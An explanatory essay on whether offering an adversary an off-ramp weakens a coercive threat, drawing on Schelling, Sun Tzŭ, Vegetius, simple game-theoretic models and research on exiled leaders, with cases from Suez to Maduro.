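# Does offering an adversary a way out weaken a coercive threat?

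## What is an off-ramp, and what makes a threat credible?

Coercion is the use of threats to change what somebody else does. In international politics, states usually threaten sanctions or military force, and they would normally prefer not to carry out the threat. An off-ramp is anything that makes it easier for the threatened state to give in or retreat, such as a pledge not to punish it afterward or wording that hides the concession. Strategists have long advised leaving an enemy such a route, which they call a "golden bridge". They have also long advised anyone making a threat to cut off their own retreat, so that nobody thinks they are bluffing. People disagree about whether giving the enemy a way out undermines that commitment, most loudly over Russia since 2022. Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "off-ramp" for several different things.

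*The Art of Coercion*, by the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025), uses library fines to show how ordinary coercion is. The library is the coercer, and the borrower with a late book is its target. The 1956 Suez crisis is a good example of coercion between states. Britain, France and Israel responded to Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal with military operations, and President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make them stop. The United States was the coercer, and its targets were Israel and two American allies, Britain and France.

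Compellence is a threat meant to make a target do something or undo something it has begun. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) gives Suez as an example. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep the target from starting. A library's late fee does both. The notice at the desk deters borrowers from keeping a book past its due date, and once that date passes, the daily charge compels them to return it. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the word "compellence", distinguished the two by who has to move. A driver who blocks a road can sit still, but a driver who wants the road cleared has to get up speed. Compellence therefore needs a deadline. It is also meant to change the status quo, while deterrence, as *Grand strategy* (McCallion 2025) notes, is meant to preserve it.

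In both deterrence and compellence, the target decides whether to comply. Biddle, following Schelling, distinguishes this kind of coercion from brute force, in which an army is strong enough to take what it wants. Coercion is hard even for strong states because it depends on the target's choice. Pauly cites estimates that American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the method, and another that the stronger side achieved its compellent aims 36 percent of the time. Biddle reports a similar figure, about 35 percent, from Alexander Downes's review of five studies. Nobody can estimate a comparable rate for deterrence with much confidence, because when deterrence succeeds nothing happens. The Atlantic Council points out that a state that backs down under compellence does so in public.

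### Credibility and resolve

Credibility is how likely the target thinks the coercer is to do what it says, so a coercer can be entirely sincere and still lack it. Resolve is a party's actual willingness to accept losses and risks rather than give way. Scholars define resolve in slightly different ways, but the difference matters little for off-ramps. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, define it broadly as willingness to stand firm in a dispute, while an older tradition measured it as the highest risk of breakdown a party would accept.

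McCallion divides credibility into capability and will. Capability is the simpler part. A mugger without a gun cannot credibly threaten to shoot. Will depends on what is at stake. In Pauly's example, a homeowner may be ready to shoot trespassers on their own land but not on the neighbour's. Severity is separate from credibility. A borrower who is certain of being fined may still keep a library book if the fine is only ten cents.

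Most doubts about a threat's credibility concern the coercer's will to carry it out. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) explains why in *National Security Strategy* by comparing threats with promises. Someone who makes a promise must provide the reward if it succeeds, whereas a coercer whose threat fails must either carry out a punishment that hurts both sides or back down. By then the target has already defied the threat, and punishing it may gain the coercer nothing. The target can foresee this, so coercers who worry about it look for ways to make backing down impossible or very damaging to themselves, which strategists call tying one's hands or burning one's bridges.

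Credibility applies to restraint as well as punishment. A target told "do this or I will punish you" has to judge both whether it would be punished if it refused and whether it would be spared if it obeyed.

### Four things people call an off-ramp

The Week's *The debate over Putin's 'off-ramps,' explained* described off-ramps as incentives that would give Vladimir Putin a face-saving way to wind down the war in Ukraine. That description combines a reward with a way of saving face, and people use the term for at least two other things.

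The most basic kind of off-ramp is what Pauly calls coercive assurance, a spoken or implied pledge that the target will escape punishment if it complies. He treats it as separate from both sticks and carrots, calling it "the conditionality of the stick". A library gives this assurance when it waives the fines on overdue books returned this month. Every coercive threat implies such an assurance, because a target that will be punished whatever it does has no reason to comply. At the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a senior Bush administration official was asked what Iran should learn from the war and replied, "Take a number." Pauly treats this as a threat without assurance, since nothing Iran did would clearly spare it. He also distinguishes assurance from the general reassurance that states give when they mean each other no harm. A coercer does mean harm, and wants the target to believe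 that it will be punished if it refuses and spared if it complies.

Assurance is easier with deterrence, because each day the coercer does nothing confirms its promise not to punish a target that complies. With compellence, the coercer may already be inflicting pain, and the target has to believe that complying will end it.

A face-saving off-ramp changes how compliance looks without changing the substance of the demand. A library's night drop-box, for example, lets a late borrower return a book without facing a librarian. A government that gives up a plan under a deterrent threat can say it never had the plan, but one that withdraws troops or dismantles a weapons plant under pressure has no similar excuse, so complying also humiliates it.

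An inducement is a reward that the coercer adds for complying. In one of Slantchev's examples, the United States invests in North Korea and builds power plants there if the North dismantles its nuclear program. Writers on sanctions often count lifting them as a reward too. Pauly objects, and he seems right. The sanctions are the punishment, so lifting them after a concession only keeps the assurance that complying will end the punishment. Confusing inducements with assurances leads to bad offers, because extra money does not reassure a target that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does.

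For a leader who has committed crimes in office, giving way can mean prison or death, and exile has traditionally offered an escape. Political Violence at Glance's *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018) contrasts Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti and Idi Amin of Uganda, who were content to retire abroad, with later rulers such as Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who clung to power. It attributes the difference to international prosecutions, which have left culpable leaders fewer places to go. According to a book review in the Foreign Service Journal (2021), the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found the same pattern using statistics and case studies, and found that leaders in civil conflicts who see no safe exile are more likely to keep fighting to the end. These are mostly rulers facing enemies at home, so the evidence applies only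 loosely to threats between states.

The American campaign against Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela shows that a coercer can offer a leader refuge without the assurances he wants. In a phone call with Donald Trump in November 2025, according to sources cited by StratNews Global, Maduro offered to step down in return for full legal amnesty for himself and his family, including an end to sanctions on them and the closure of his case at the International Criminal Court. He also asked for sanctions to be lifted from more than 100 Venezuelan officials and for his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, to run an interim government until new elections. Trump rejected most of these requests in under fifteen minutes and gave Maduro a week to leave with his family for any destination he chose.

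So Maduro asked mainly for assurance, and also for a handover that would look orderly, while Trump offered him a refuge. Trump could not have given all of that assurance, because the US government does not control the court. Latin Times (2026), relaying a New York Times report, says Maduro also turned down a late-December offer of exile in Turkey. On 3 January 2026 the United States launched a "large-scale strike" (Garcia Cano and Toropin 2026), captured him and flew him out of the country.

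Outsiders can't easily tell why Maduro refused. He may have expected prosecutors to follow him abroad, or he may have thought the threat was a bluff. Latin Times also reports that he had been dismissing the threats in public and dancing to a remix of one of his own speeches, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. It adds that these appearances helped some of Trump's team decide to go ahead.

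All four kinds of off-ramp are exits for the target. The coercer has its own exit, the freedom not to carry out its threat after the target defies it. In Pauly's decision tree, the coercer makes a threat, the target concedes or defies, and the coercer then punishes or holds back. Holding back after a concession keeps the coercer's assurance, while holding back after defiance uses the coercer's own exit. People probably confuse the two because the coercer holds back in both cases. A critic who objects that an off-ramp shows weakness is often thinking of holding back after defiance, while the person proposing it means holding back after a concession. Slantchev advises coercers to treat the two kinds of exit differently, by removing their own and giving the opponent many.

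### The target's choice in one line

A small piece of arithmetic helps to keep the exits distinct. It is an illustration and not a published result. Let D be the damage the coercer threatens and c the cost to the target of conceding, humiliation included, both on the same arbitrary scale. Let p be the chance, as the target sees it, that punishment follows defiance, and q the chance that punishment follows compliance. A target that defies expects to lose p × D. A target that complies loses c for certain and expects to lose a further q × D. It complies if the second total is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

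c < (p − q) × D

If D = 100, p = 0.6, q = 0.2 and c = 50, the right side is 0.4 × 100 = 40. This is less than c, so the target defies, even though it thinks the threat is more likely real than not and the threatened damage is twice the cost of conceding. With the other values unchanged, the target would concede if c were below 40, q below 0.1, p above 0.7 or D above 125.

If p equals q, the right side is zero and no amount of damage will make the target concede. Because p − q can never be more than 1, a target that would lose more than D by conceding will defy even a certain threat with a perfect assurance. This is often the case when the demand is that a regime give up power.

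Cebul and colleagues describe a target's reasoning in much the same way. They write that a rational target asks how likely the coercer is to follow through if the target resists, and to refrain from further demands if the target complies. The second question is somewhat broader than q, because a new demand is not quite the same as the punishment originally threatened, but it plays the same role in the target's decision.

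In the standard economic model of crime, punishing an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as letting a guilty one go, because the first makes obeying the law less worthwhile and the second makes breaking it less risky. The inequality has the same symmetry, since raising q by 0.1 hurts the coercer as much as lowering p by 0.1. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) show that when people dislike risk, wrongful punishment weakens deterrence more than missed punishment does. Something similar plausibly holds for states, because a target that has already lost c has less left, and the same blow may hurt it more. If so, the inequality understates how much assurance matters. It also leaves out other things, such as partial concessions and what the target expects to happen in the next crisis.

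Each exit changes a different part of the sum:

| Exit | Intended or direct effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Lowers q | Works only as far as the target believes it |
| Face-saving form | Lowers c | Reduces the humiliation, not the material loss |
| Inducement | Lowers c by the value of the reward | The target will discount a reward it may never see; q stays where it was |
| Refuge | Lowers c for the ruler | Lowers q only if the coercer cannot or will not reach the ruler there; does little for those who stay behind |
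| The coercer's own exit | Lowers p | Makes defiance safer |

The first four may also lower p, as the last one does, because an offer of a way out gives the target information about the coercer. If the target concludes that a coercer so keen to settle would rather not strike, p falls along with c or q. When D is 100, a fall of 0.1 in p cancels a fall of 10 in c or 0.1 in q. An off-ramp therefore helps only when the fall in c, plus D times the fall in q, is larger than D times the fall in p. Removing off-ramps may not solve the problem, because steps that raise p can also raise q, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma.

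## Do "leave the enemy a way out" and "burn your bridges" contradict each other?

The two maxims do not contradict each other, because the first is to keep the enemy's line of retreat open and the second is to destroy your own. A commander can do both, and Sun Tzŭ recommends both in *The Art of War*, a Chinese treatise from around 500 BC. The maxims do conflict when both sides burn their bridges at the same time, because then neither side has a way out.

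### What Sun Tzŭ advised

In Lionel Giles's English translation, the advice is "When you surround an army, leave an outlet free," and the next sentence warns against pressing a desperate enemy too hard. Giles includes remarks by later Chinese commentators, who explain that trapped men fight harder. One of them, Ho Shih, describes how a far larger Khitan army surrounded a small Chinese force in 945. The country was so dry that the Chinese soldiers squeezed lumps of mud for water. Their general, Fu Yen-ch'ing, preferred death to captivity, so he attacked with his cavalry during a sandstorm and broke through.

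The commentator Tu Mu reads the outlet as a trick. He writes that it is meant to make the enemy believe in a road to safety so that he will not fight with the courage of despair, and adds, "After that, you may crush him." Giles agrees that Sun Tzŭ does not intend to let the enemy escape. On this reading the outlet is a false assurance that lowers the target's estimate of q, the chance of punishment after compliance, while the real chance stays close to 1. That may win a battle, but it is a poor choice for a coercer that expects to make more threats, because future targets will remember what happened to the last one that complied.

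The advice for the general's own troops is the reverse. He should put them where they cannot escape, so that they "prefer death to flight". He should burn his boats, break his cooking-pots, and behave like a man who has climbed to a height and kicked away the ladder. The commentary on another passage describes the rebel Huan Hsuan, who did the opposite. In 404 he fought a naval battle on the Yangtze with far more men than his pursuers had, but kept a light boat tied to the side of his war-junk in case he needed to flee. His soldiers lost heart, and an attack with fireships routed them.

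Both maxims apply to a siege in 532. A great army surrounded the general Kao Huan but left gaps in its lines, whether by design or through carelessness. Kao Huan blocked the gaps with oxen and donkeys roped together. His men saw that they had to win or die, and they charged so fiercely that the surrounding army broke. Tu Mu points out that blocking one's own way out is the converse of leaving one for a surrounded enemy. The gaps offered Kao Huan's army a way out, and he burned his bridges by closing them. An exit therefore does a coercer little good if the target can close it and gains by doing so.

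A defender can even get the enemy to close off the defenders' own way out. T'ien Tan, besieged in the city of Chi-mo, let the besiegers hear that he feared they would cut off their prisoners' noses and dig up the ancestral tombs outside the walls. When they did both, the inhabitants became terrified of being captured and defended themselves more stubbornly than ever.

Neither maxim always holds. Huang-fu Sung, a general of the Later Han dynasty, decided to attack some worn-out rebels as they gave up a siege. His colleague Tung Cho objected that one should not press a retreating host or pursue desperate men. Huang-fu Sung replied that these men were exhausted and disorganised, not desperate, and he routed them. Sun Tzŭ also warns that tethering the horses and burying the chariot wheels will not hold an army together if its men lack unity. The commentators chose their stories because they fit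 the advice, so the stories show how it could work but not how often it does.

### Where the "golden bridge" comes from

The phrase "golden bridge", meaning a way for an enemy to retreat, reached modern strategists through Vegetius, a Roman writer of the fourth century AD. People often credit it to Sun Tzŭ, but his text mentions only an outlet. In *De Re Militari (Roman Military Institutions)*, Vegetius explains why a general should make it easier for a beaten enemy to flee. He praises a maxim of the Roman commander Scipio, which John Clarke translated into English in 1767 as "a golden bridge should be made for a flying enemy".

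The Latin seems plainer. *Milicia k*, an entry in the Electronic Manipulus florum (an online edition of a medieval anthology), quotes the same passage, but there Scipio says only that one should find the enemy a way ("uiam") to flee. Clarke probably added the gold and the bridge himself or took them from a proverb he knew. Schelling also attributes the golden-bridge wording to Scipio in a footnote, which may have helped the attribution spread.

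Vegetius advised leaving an enemy a way out because it makes them easier to kill. He argues that men with no hope of escape become a match for a stronger army, whereas men who can run throw away their weapons to run faster, and their pursuers then kill them in great numbers at little risk, with more killed when the fleeing army is larger. By the end of the nineteenth century, building the enemy a bridge had acquired a gentler meaning. Brewer's 1894 dictionary entry, *Bridge of Gold*, defines making someone a bridge of gold as letting him retreat from a false position without losing dignity. Diplomats now use the phrase in Brewer's sense, to mean a face-saving off-ramp. Vegetius gives them some support for the idea that cornered people resist harder, but none for the idea that an enemy who accepts the way out will be safe afterwards.

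A story about a real bridge comes closer to the modern meaning. Plutarch's *Themistocles*, in a 1914 translation, describes an argument among the Greeks after they beat the Persian king Xerxes's fleet at Salamis in 480 BC. Themistocles, sounding out his colleague Aristides, proposed sailing to the Hellespont and breaking the bridge of boats that led back to Asia. Aristides objected that Xerxes had so far watched the war at his ease from under a golden parasol, but would take charge in person and dare anything if the Greeks trapped him in Europe with his huge army. He said it would be better to build a second bridge beside the first. Themistocles then sent Xerxes word that the Greeks meant to destroy the bridge, and urged him to leave quickly.

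The Greeks in this story wanted Xerxes gone, so they had no reason to ambush him as he left. Themistocles's message also set a deadline for leaving, which compellence requires.

### Schelling's two exits

Schelling set out the modern version in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Suppose there is a bridge behind you, and an enemy thinks you would run across it if he kept advancing. He may then advance until only your retreat can prevent a clash, expecting you to see that retreating is in your interest. If you have burned the bridge, you can only resist, whatever you would have preferred, and he has to decide how to respond.

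In Sun Tzŭ, the missing exit changes how a general's own soldiers fight, whereas in Schelling it changes what the enemy expects, and the soldiers need not be any braver than before. The enemy therefore has to know about it. A general who burned a bridge in secret might still make his troops fight harder, but he wouldn't deter the enemy. For this reason, Slantchev says that a side removing its own choices should do so visibly and irreversibly.

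Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding work of game theory but not the work itself. In 1960 he wrote that burning one's bridges might be enough to undo an opponent.

Schelling discusses leaving the enemy a way out two pages after he introduces burning bridges. His example is Xenophon, the Greek soldier and writer who marched with an army across Persia. Facing an attack he had not sought, Xenophon placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine and said he would like the enemy to think it easy to retreat in any direction. When he had to storm a hill, he attacked from only some sides and left the defenders a way to escape. Schelling adds that Ptolemy, one of Alexander the Great's officers, left a similar gap when he surrounded a hill, and that police use the same principle to control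 riots.

Schelling connects the two pieces of advice through the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which holds responsible whichever party could still have prevented an accident when the other no longer could. He argues that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the other with the last chance to turn aside. This only works if the other side can turn aside, so a coercer that burns its own bridge has a reason of its own to leave the target a way out.

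Slantchev finds an example of the mistake in the *Iliad*. The besieged Trojans keep trying to burn the Greek ships, which would have stranded the Greeks at Troy when the Trojans wanted them to leave.

### When both sides burn their bridges

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, they crash. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, in full view of the other, has burned a bridge. The other driver can now only swerve or crash.

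Slantchev gives a crisis game with the same structure. Each side either escalates or backs down. If one escalates alone, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither escalates, both get 0, and if both do, both get −5. When neither side can commit itself in advance, the game has an equilibrium in which each escalates one time in five, so the chance that both escalate is 4 percent and each side's expected payoff is −0.2. If one side burns its bridge first, it has to escalate. The other side must then choose between −1 and −5, so it backs down, and the side that burned its bridge gets 1.

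The threat succeeds here only because the second side loses little by backing down. Suppose it would lose 6 instead, perhaps because its leaders expect a coup if they give way. It would then prefer a collision, in which it loses 5, and the first side, having given up its own choice, would lose 5 too. An off-ramp that reduced the loss from backing down from 6 to 4 would make the threat work again. This is the clearest case for combining the two maxims, because the more firmly a coercer has committed itself, the more it needs the target to have an exit it will use.

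If both sides burn their bridges, they are certain to collide, even though either would have won by doing so alone. An illustrative extension of Slantchev's example gives a rough idea of the danger. Both sides decide at the same moment whether to burn their bridges, and they play the ordinary game if neither does. In the equilibrium where the two behave alike, each burns its bridges with probability 3/13, or about 23 percent. The chance of disaster rises from 4 percent to 7.7 percent, and each side's expected result falls from −0.2 to about −0.38. In other equilibria, only one side burns its bridges and wins, but both sides would like to be that one.

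So the order of moves matters a great deal. Slantchev warns that if the opponent has already removed its own choices, leaving it the next move leads automatically to disaster. Chang Yu, another commentator on Sun Tzŭ, similarly advised generals not to push an enemy to extremes once he has burned his boats, smashed his cooking-pots and staked everything on one battle. That advice is useful only to a side that is still free to stop pushing. Whether governments really give up that freedom or only claim to is a separate question.

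### A model of both strategies

The game of Chicken allows each side only two moves and leaves out how hard each side fights. In *Bridge Burning and Escape Routes*, the economist Paul Pecorino (2018) models a contest in which each side chooses how much effort to put into winning. In his model, burning your bridges raises your own loss if you are beaten, and leaving the enemy an escape route lowers theirs.

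Pecorino also uses examples from outside battle. The boxer Cassius Clay, later Muhammad Ali, said that he boasted so much before a fight that he would have to leave the country if he lost, and that this made him fight harder. As an example of someone with no way out, Pecorino cites an August 2018 newspaper article arguing that Nicolás Maduro might be clinging to power because he could not expect a peaceful exile.

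The chance that the target wins depends on the two sides' efforts, through a formula that economists took from Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. Calling the target's effort X and the coercer's effort Y, it is:

aXʳ / (aXʳ + Yʳ)

The number a is the target's built-in advantage, with 1 meaning an even contest. The scale parameter r measures how strongly effort affects the odds. In an even contest, a side that puts in twice as much effort as the other has odds of 2 to 1 when r is 1, and about 2.8 to 1 when r is 1.5. When r is below 1, doubling effort less than doubles the odds. Pecorino considers values of r between 0 and 2.

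Each side gains something if it wins, suffers a loss if it is beaten, and cannot recover the effort it spends in either case. Its stake is the sum of the gain and the loss. The coercer first changes either its own loss or the target's, and the target sees the change. Each side then decides whether to enter the contest for a tiny fee. If only one side enters, the other concedes and takes its loss without spending any effort. If both enter, they fight.

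Let R be the coercer's stake divided by the target's. If both sides fight and each chooses the effort that serves it best given the other's, the target's chance of winning is a / (a + Rʳ). The side with more at stake fights harder and wins more often. Burning its own bridges raises the coercer's stake, and leaving an escape route lowers the target's, so both strategies improve the coercer's chances. Leaving an escape route has no downside for the coercer in this model, but burning a bridge makes defeat worse if the coercer loses.

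Pecorino proves that, as long as both sides keep fighting, an escape route always raises both sides' expected payoffs. Burning one's own bridges always lowers one's own payoff if the fighting continues, and can raise it only by making the target concede. With a limited self-imposed loss and a tiny entry fee, this requires r to be above 1. The target concedes when (r − 1) × Rʳ is greater than a, which means the stakes are too lopsided for fighting to be worthwhile. An escape route can also bring this about.

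Suppose the contest is even (a = 1), and each side gains 10 if it wins and loses 10 if it is beaten. Pecorino's equations then give the following results, ignoring the entry fee:

| r | What the coercer does | Coercer's chance of winning | Coercer expects | Target expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 50% | −5 | −5 |
| 1 | Cuts the target's loss to 0 | 67% | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 | Raises its own loss to 20 | 60% | −9.2 | −6.8 |
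| 1.5 | Nothing | 50% | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| 1.5 | Cuts the target's loss to 5 | 61% | −5.0 | −4.5 |
| 1.5 | Cuts the target's loss to 0 | Target concedes | +10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Raises its own loss to 20 | 65% | −10.8 | −9.8 |
| 1.5 | Raises its own loss to 22 | Target concedes | +10 | −10 |

When r is 1 and the coercer does nothing, each side has a stake of 20 and spends 5 on the fight. Both expect to end up worse off than if there had been no dispute, but neither concedes, because conceding means losing 10. With an escape route, the target has less to fear from defeat and spends only 2.2, so the coercer can cut its own spending to 4.4. Much of the joint gain comes from this reduced effort. When the coercer burns its bridge instead, its own spending rises to 7.2 while the target's falls only from 5 to 4.8. The coercer wins more often but is worse off overall than if it had done nothing.

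At r = 1.5, burning bridges can work only if the coercer goes far enough. A self-imposed loss of 20 leaves it expecting −10.8, worse than the −7.5 it would get by doing nothing. At 22, the target gives up and the coercer collects 10. The threshold is about 21.75, and a coercer that falls slightly short of it ends up in a harder fight with more to lose. An escape route also has a threshold, since the target concedes once its loss falls below about 2.6, but stopping short does no harm. Cutting the target's loss only to 5 still improves the coercer's result from −7.5 to −5.0. In practice nobody knows r, so comparing what happens after a mistake seems to be a better way to measure the advantage of escape routes than comparing the cases in which both strategies succeed.

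In the model, the escape route lowers the target's loss whether the target concedes at once or fights and is beaten, whereas a real coercer would normally offer easier terms only to a target that complied. With the same numbers, making the offer conditional on compliance works better. When r is 1, a target that expects −5 from fighting would concede if it would lose less than 5 by conceding, and the coercer would get its 10 without a fight. By this measure, Pecorino's results understate how much a believable way out can help a coercer.

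The model also makes the escape route look better by covering only a single battle. Pecorino notes that the coercer may have to fight an escaped enemy again, which makes victory worth less. Even so, in the example where r is 1 and the target's loss is 0, the value of the coercer's victory would have to fall from 10 to about 4.4 before the escape route stopped helping the coercer. Later battles also weaken the case for burning bridges, because a more complete defeat for one side leaves the other side stronger next time, which gives that stronger side more reason to fight now.

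The model also assumes that both sides know everything about the contest, including each other's stakes. The target therefore learns nothing from an open exit, so the model leaves out the risk that offering one can make the threat less believable.

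## How could an open exit weaken a threat?

A target that is offered a way out may decide that the coercer is afraid to fight. This is the most common objection to making such an offer. Two other objections would apply even if the target learned nothing about the coercer from the offer. States may start more disputes if they can always back out with little loss, and an enemy that gets away may come back stronger.

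### What a target may infer from an offer

A target may take the offer of a way out as a sign that the coercer doubts it can win easily, because a coercer that expected an easy win would not seem to need to help its target save face. The target may then hold out, hoping that the threat is a bluff or that a better offer will follow. Critics of French president Emmanuel Macron made a similar argument in 2022, after he warned against humiliating Russia.

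A small loss of credibility can cancel the benefit of an off-ramp. The target in the earlier example defied with D at 100, c at 50, p at 0.6 and q at 0.2. If a face-saving formula cuts c, the cost of conceding, to 35 and changes nothing else, the target gives in. It gives in only while p, the chance of punishment after defiance, stays above 0.55. If the offer itself lowers p to 0.5, the target still defies. If p falls below 0.45, the coercer would have done better to offer nothing.

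How far p falls depends on which coercers make such offers. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the target sees a 60 percent chance that its opponent is resolute and will certainly punish defiance, and a 40 percent chance that it is bluffing. Suppose also that bluffers always offer a way out. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, p stays above 0.55 if resolute coercers make the same offer at least 82 percent of the time. It drops below 0.45 only if they make it less than about 55 percent of the time. If they always make it, the target learns nothing from the offer and p stays at 0.6.

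The objection therefore holds only if resolute coercers seldom offer exits, and it isn't obvious why they would hold back. Even a coercer that is sure to win avoids the losses of a fight when the target concedes, and in Pecorino's model an escape route improves the coercer's own result. But if everybody believes that only weak coercers offer a way out, the belief could be self-fulfilling, because resolute coercers will avoid offering one.

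Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that threats and reassurance also require a coercer to send conflicting signals. A state making a threat has reason to exaggerate how far its goals clash with the other side's, so that it seems to care enough about the dispute to fight, while a state offering reassurance has reason to exaggerate how well their goals fit together. Yoder concludes that a coercer has to signal "intermediate compatibility", meaning enough hostility to make the threat believable but not so much that the target expects to be punished whatever it does.

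Yoder argues that reassurances are generally harder to make believable than threats, partly because even a sincere state usually has to give something up to signal good intent. If it cuts its forces, for example, it becomes more vulnerable to everyone else. A leader can make a threat more believable by issuing it in public, so that voters or allies will punish a retreat, and a leader who means to carry out the threat loses nothing by doing this. Public promises of restraint are less effective because voters seem to care less about them. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished leaders less for breaking an assurance than for abandoning a threat, or did not punish them at all.

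Shifts in power make reassurance harder still. A rising state that behaves well while it is weak may behave differently once it is strong, so its good behaviour proves little. A rising state that is already willing to fight will probably become more willing, which makes its threats more believable. States also have different reasons to be honest about what they want. In a dispute, a state gains by admitting which issues matter most to it. In Yoder's example, the United States acknowledged in the 1960s that it would back down over Czechoslovakia to make its commitment to Berlin more credible. But a hostile state that wants to seem friendly will attribute its behaviour to an issue the other side cares little about, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it described its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

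This asymmetry gives critics of off-ramps a better argument than simply saying that offers look weak. If targets rarely believe assurances, an offer might lower p a little and leave q, the chance of punishment after compliance, unchanged. The coercer would then lose credibility without gaining anything. But the asymmetry also supports the other side. If threats are easier to make believable than assurances, many coercers will already have more credibility than they need and too little assurance. Pauly counted about thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances in the US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987. A government with that record is unlikely to seem timid because it adds an assurance.

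Yoder's conflict between the two signals also applies less to off-ramps than to reassurance between states that hope to be friends. A coercer only has to show that it will stop once it gets a particular thing, not that its goals are compatible with the target's. In the Berlin example, the United States made its threat more believable by saying where its demands ended. An offer with definite limits may therefore reduce p less than a general display of goodwill would. When the target has no reason to fear further demands, even a limited assurance may be unnecessary. Yoder reports that in formal models, assurances are justified when the target would otherwise attack first because it expects a concession to leave it weaker and facing demands it could not accept.

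### Cheap exits and cheap aggression

An off-ramp that ends one crisis can encourage later ones by leading states to expect a similar way out. Suppose a state is considering seizing territory that it values at 60 on the same scale as before. It sees a 40 percent chance of keeping the territory and a 60 percent chance that a coercer will force it to withdraw. Its expected gain is 0.4 × 60 = 24. If withdrawing would mean a loss of 50, its expected loss is 0.6 × 50 = 30, and the seizure is not worth trying. If the state can count on a face-saving formula that reduces the loss to 35, its expected loss is only 0.6 × 35 = 21, and the seizure becomes a reasonable gamble.

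The calculation only works if the state expects the off-ramp before it acts, and it leaves out what happens when a leader cannot stop without losing much. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that leaders concede more readily when the outcome of a dispute has less effect on their hold on power and when losing office is less dangerous to them. They found that this theory predicted which kinds of nondemocratic government were more often involved in wars. Democratic leaders usually fare well after leaving office, which Debs and Goemans think helps to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. If safe exits mainly encouraged aggression, one would expect leaders with safe retirements to fight more. However, democracies differ from other states in many ways, and being able to leave office safely is not quite the same as being able to end an invasion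 without losing much.

Exile offers a better test, because it became much less safe for some rulers and not for others. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) compares "culpable" leaders, who had presided over mass atrocities, with other leaders before and after 1998. That year, states agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and Britain arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile. Krcmaric writes in Political Violence at a Glance that no foreign state had previously arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes. Before 1998, the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Since then, culpable leaders have been about six times less likely to go.

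The comparison is persuasive because many other changes in the late 1990s would have affected both groups. Krcmaric's dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), found that before 1998 civil conflicts lasted about as long under culpable leaders as under others, but afterwards they lasted significantly longer under culpable ones. It also found that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before.

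So closing the exit seems to have discouraged leaders from committing atrocities and made those who had committed them harder to remove. Krcmaric calls this the justice dilemma. The evidence supports the argument that an exit makes aggression less risky for leaders, although the finding on atrocities is the weakest of the three. That finding rests on a comparison between two periods, so anything else that made atrocities rarer after 1998 could account for part of the fall.

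Other researchers also doubt the pattern in exile. In *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022) examined 91 leaders who went into exile after political upheavals between 1970 and 2014. They plotted how badly each leader had abused human rights in office and saw no decline since the late 1990s. This is not a strong objection, because their data cover only leaders who went into exile and so cannot show how many abusive leaders stayed put. They also measured abuse on a five-point scale of political terror, which is not a record of mass atrocities.

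The Syrian ruler Bashar al-Assad is a more awkward case for Krcmaric's argument. In 2018 Krcmaric listed him among the brutal leaders who preferred to cling to power, but Assad has since lost power and fled to Moscow. Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end or a launching pad for opposition* cites a New York Times investigation that describes him dining well, shopping for luxuries and playing video games. Two other ousted presidents, Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine and Askar Akayev of Kyrgyzstan, also found shelter in Russia. Assad fits the argument in one respect, since he left only when he had lost. But prosecutors cannot rule out exile for a leader whom a powerful state is willing to shelter.

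The dilemma also creates a problem of timing for coercers. Before any leader has committed a crime, they want every leader to believe there will be no way out, but once a leader has committed one and is fighting on, they want to offer him a way out. A leader who foresees this will not take the earlier refusal very seriously. An independent court partly solves the problem because governments cannot easily call it off, but for the same reason they cannot promise a leader safety from it when they want him to go. Tying their hands in this way strengthens deterrence but weakens compellence.

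### Enemies who come back

A coercer that lets its enemy escape may have to fight again on worse terms. Yoder's argument about shifting power implies that an enemy's promise to behave is least credible when the enemy is temporarily weak and expects to recover.

In *I'll Be Back?*, Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023) found that countries with a former leader in exile were more prone to instability, including civil conflicts, coups and protests. Because countries that drive out their leaders are often unstable anyway, the researchers also compared leaders who escaped into exile with leaders who were killed, and again linked exile to more instability at home. Some doubt remains about whether exile causes the instability, because a leader with loyal followers or foreign friends may be both more likely to escape and better able to make trouble afterwards.

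Exiled leaders often return, too. Of the 91 exiles that Kubota and colleagues studied, 53 returned home, after an average of more than six and a half years. Among those 53, 58 percent regained some public office and 19 percent became head of state again, or about a third and one in nine of all the exiles. Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa (2025) describe the results of their published dataset more strongly in *Life after exile*, writing that most exiled leaders "eventually return home and resume power". On the 2022 figures, that would be true only of those who returned, and only if "power" includes lesser offices.

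Many of these returns did not resemble a second invasion, since more than 70 percent of the returning leaders had their home country's permission. The dataset also includes victims of coups, such as Archbishop Makarios of Cyprus, whom rebels overthrew in 1974. He lobbied the UN Security Council from exile and was back as president five months later. Someone who wanted to restore the elected government would have counted his return as a success. The conditions of exile also matter. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who fell from power in Tunisia in 2011, lived in Saudi Arabia under a ban on political activity and died there in 2019 without going home.

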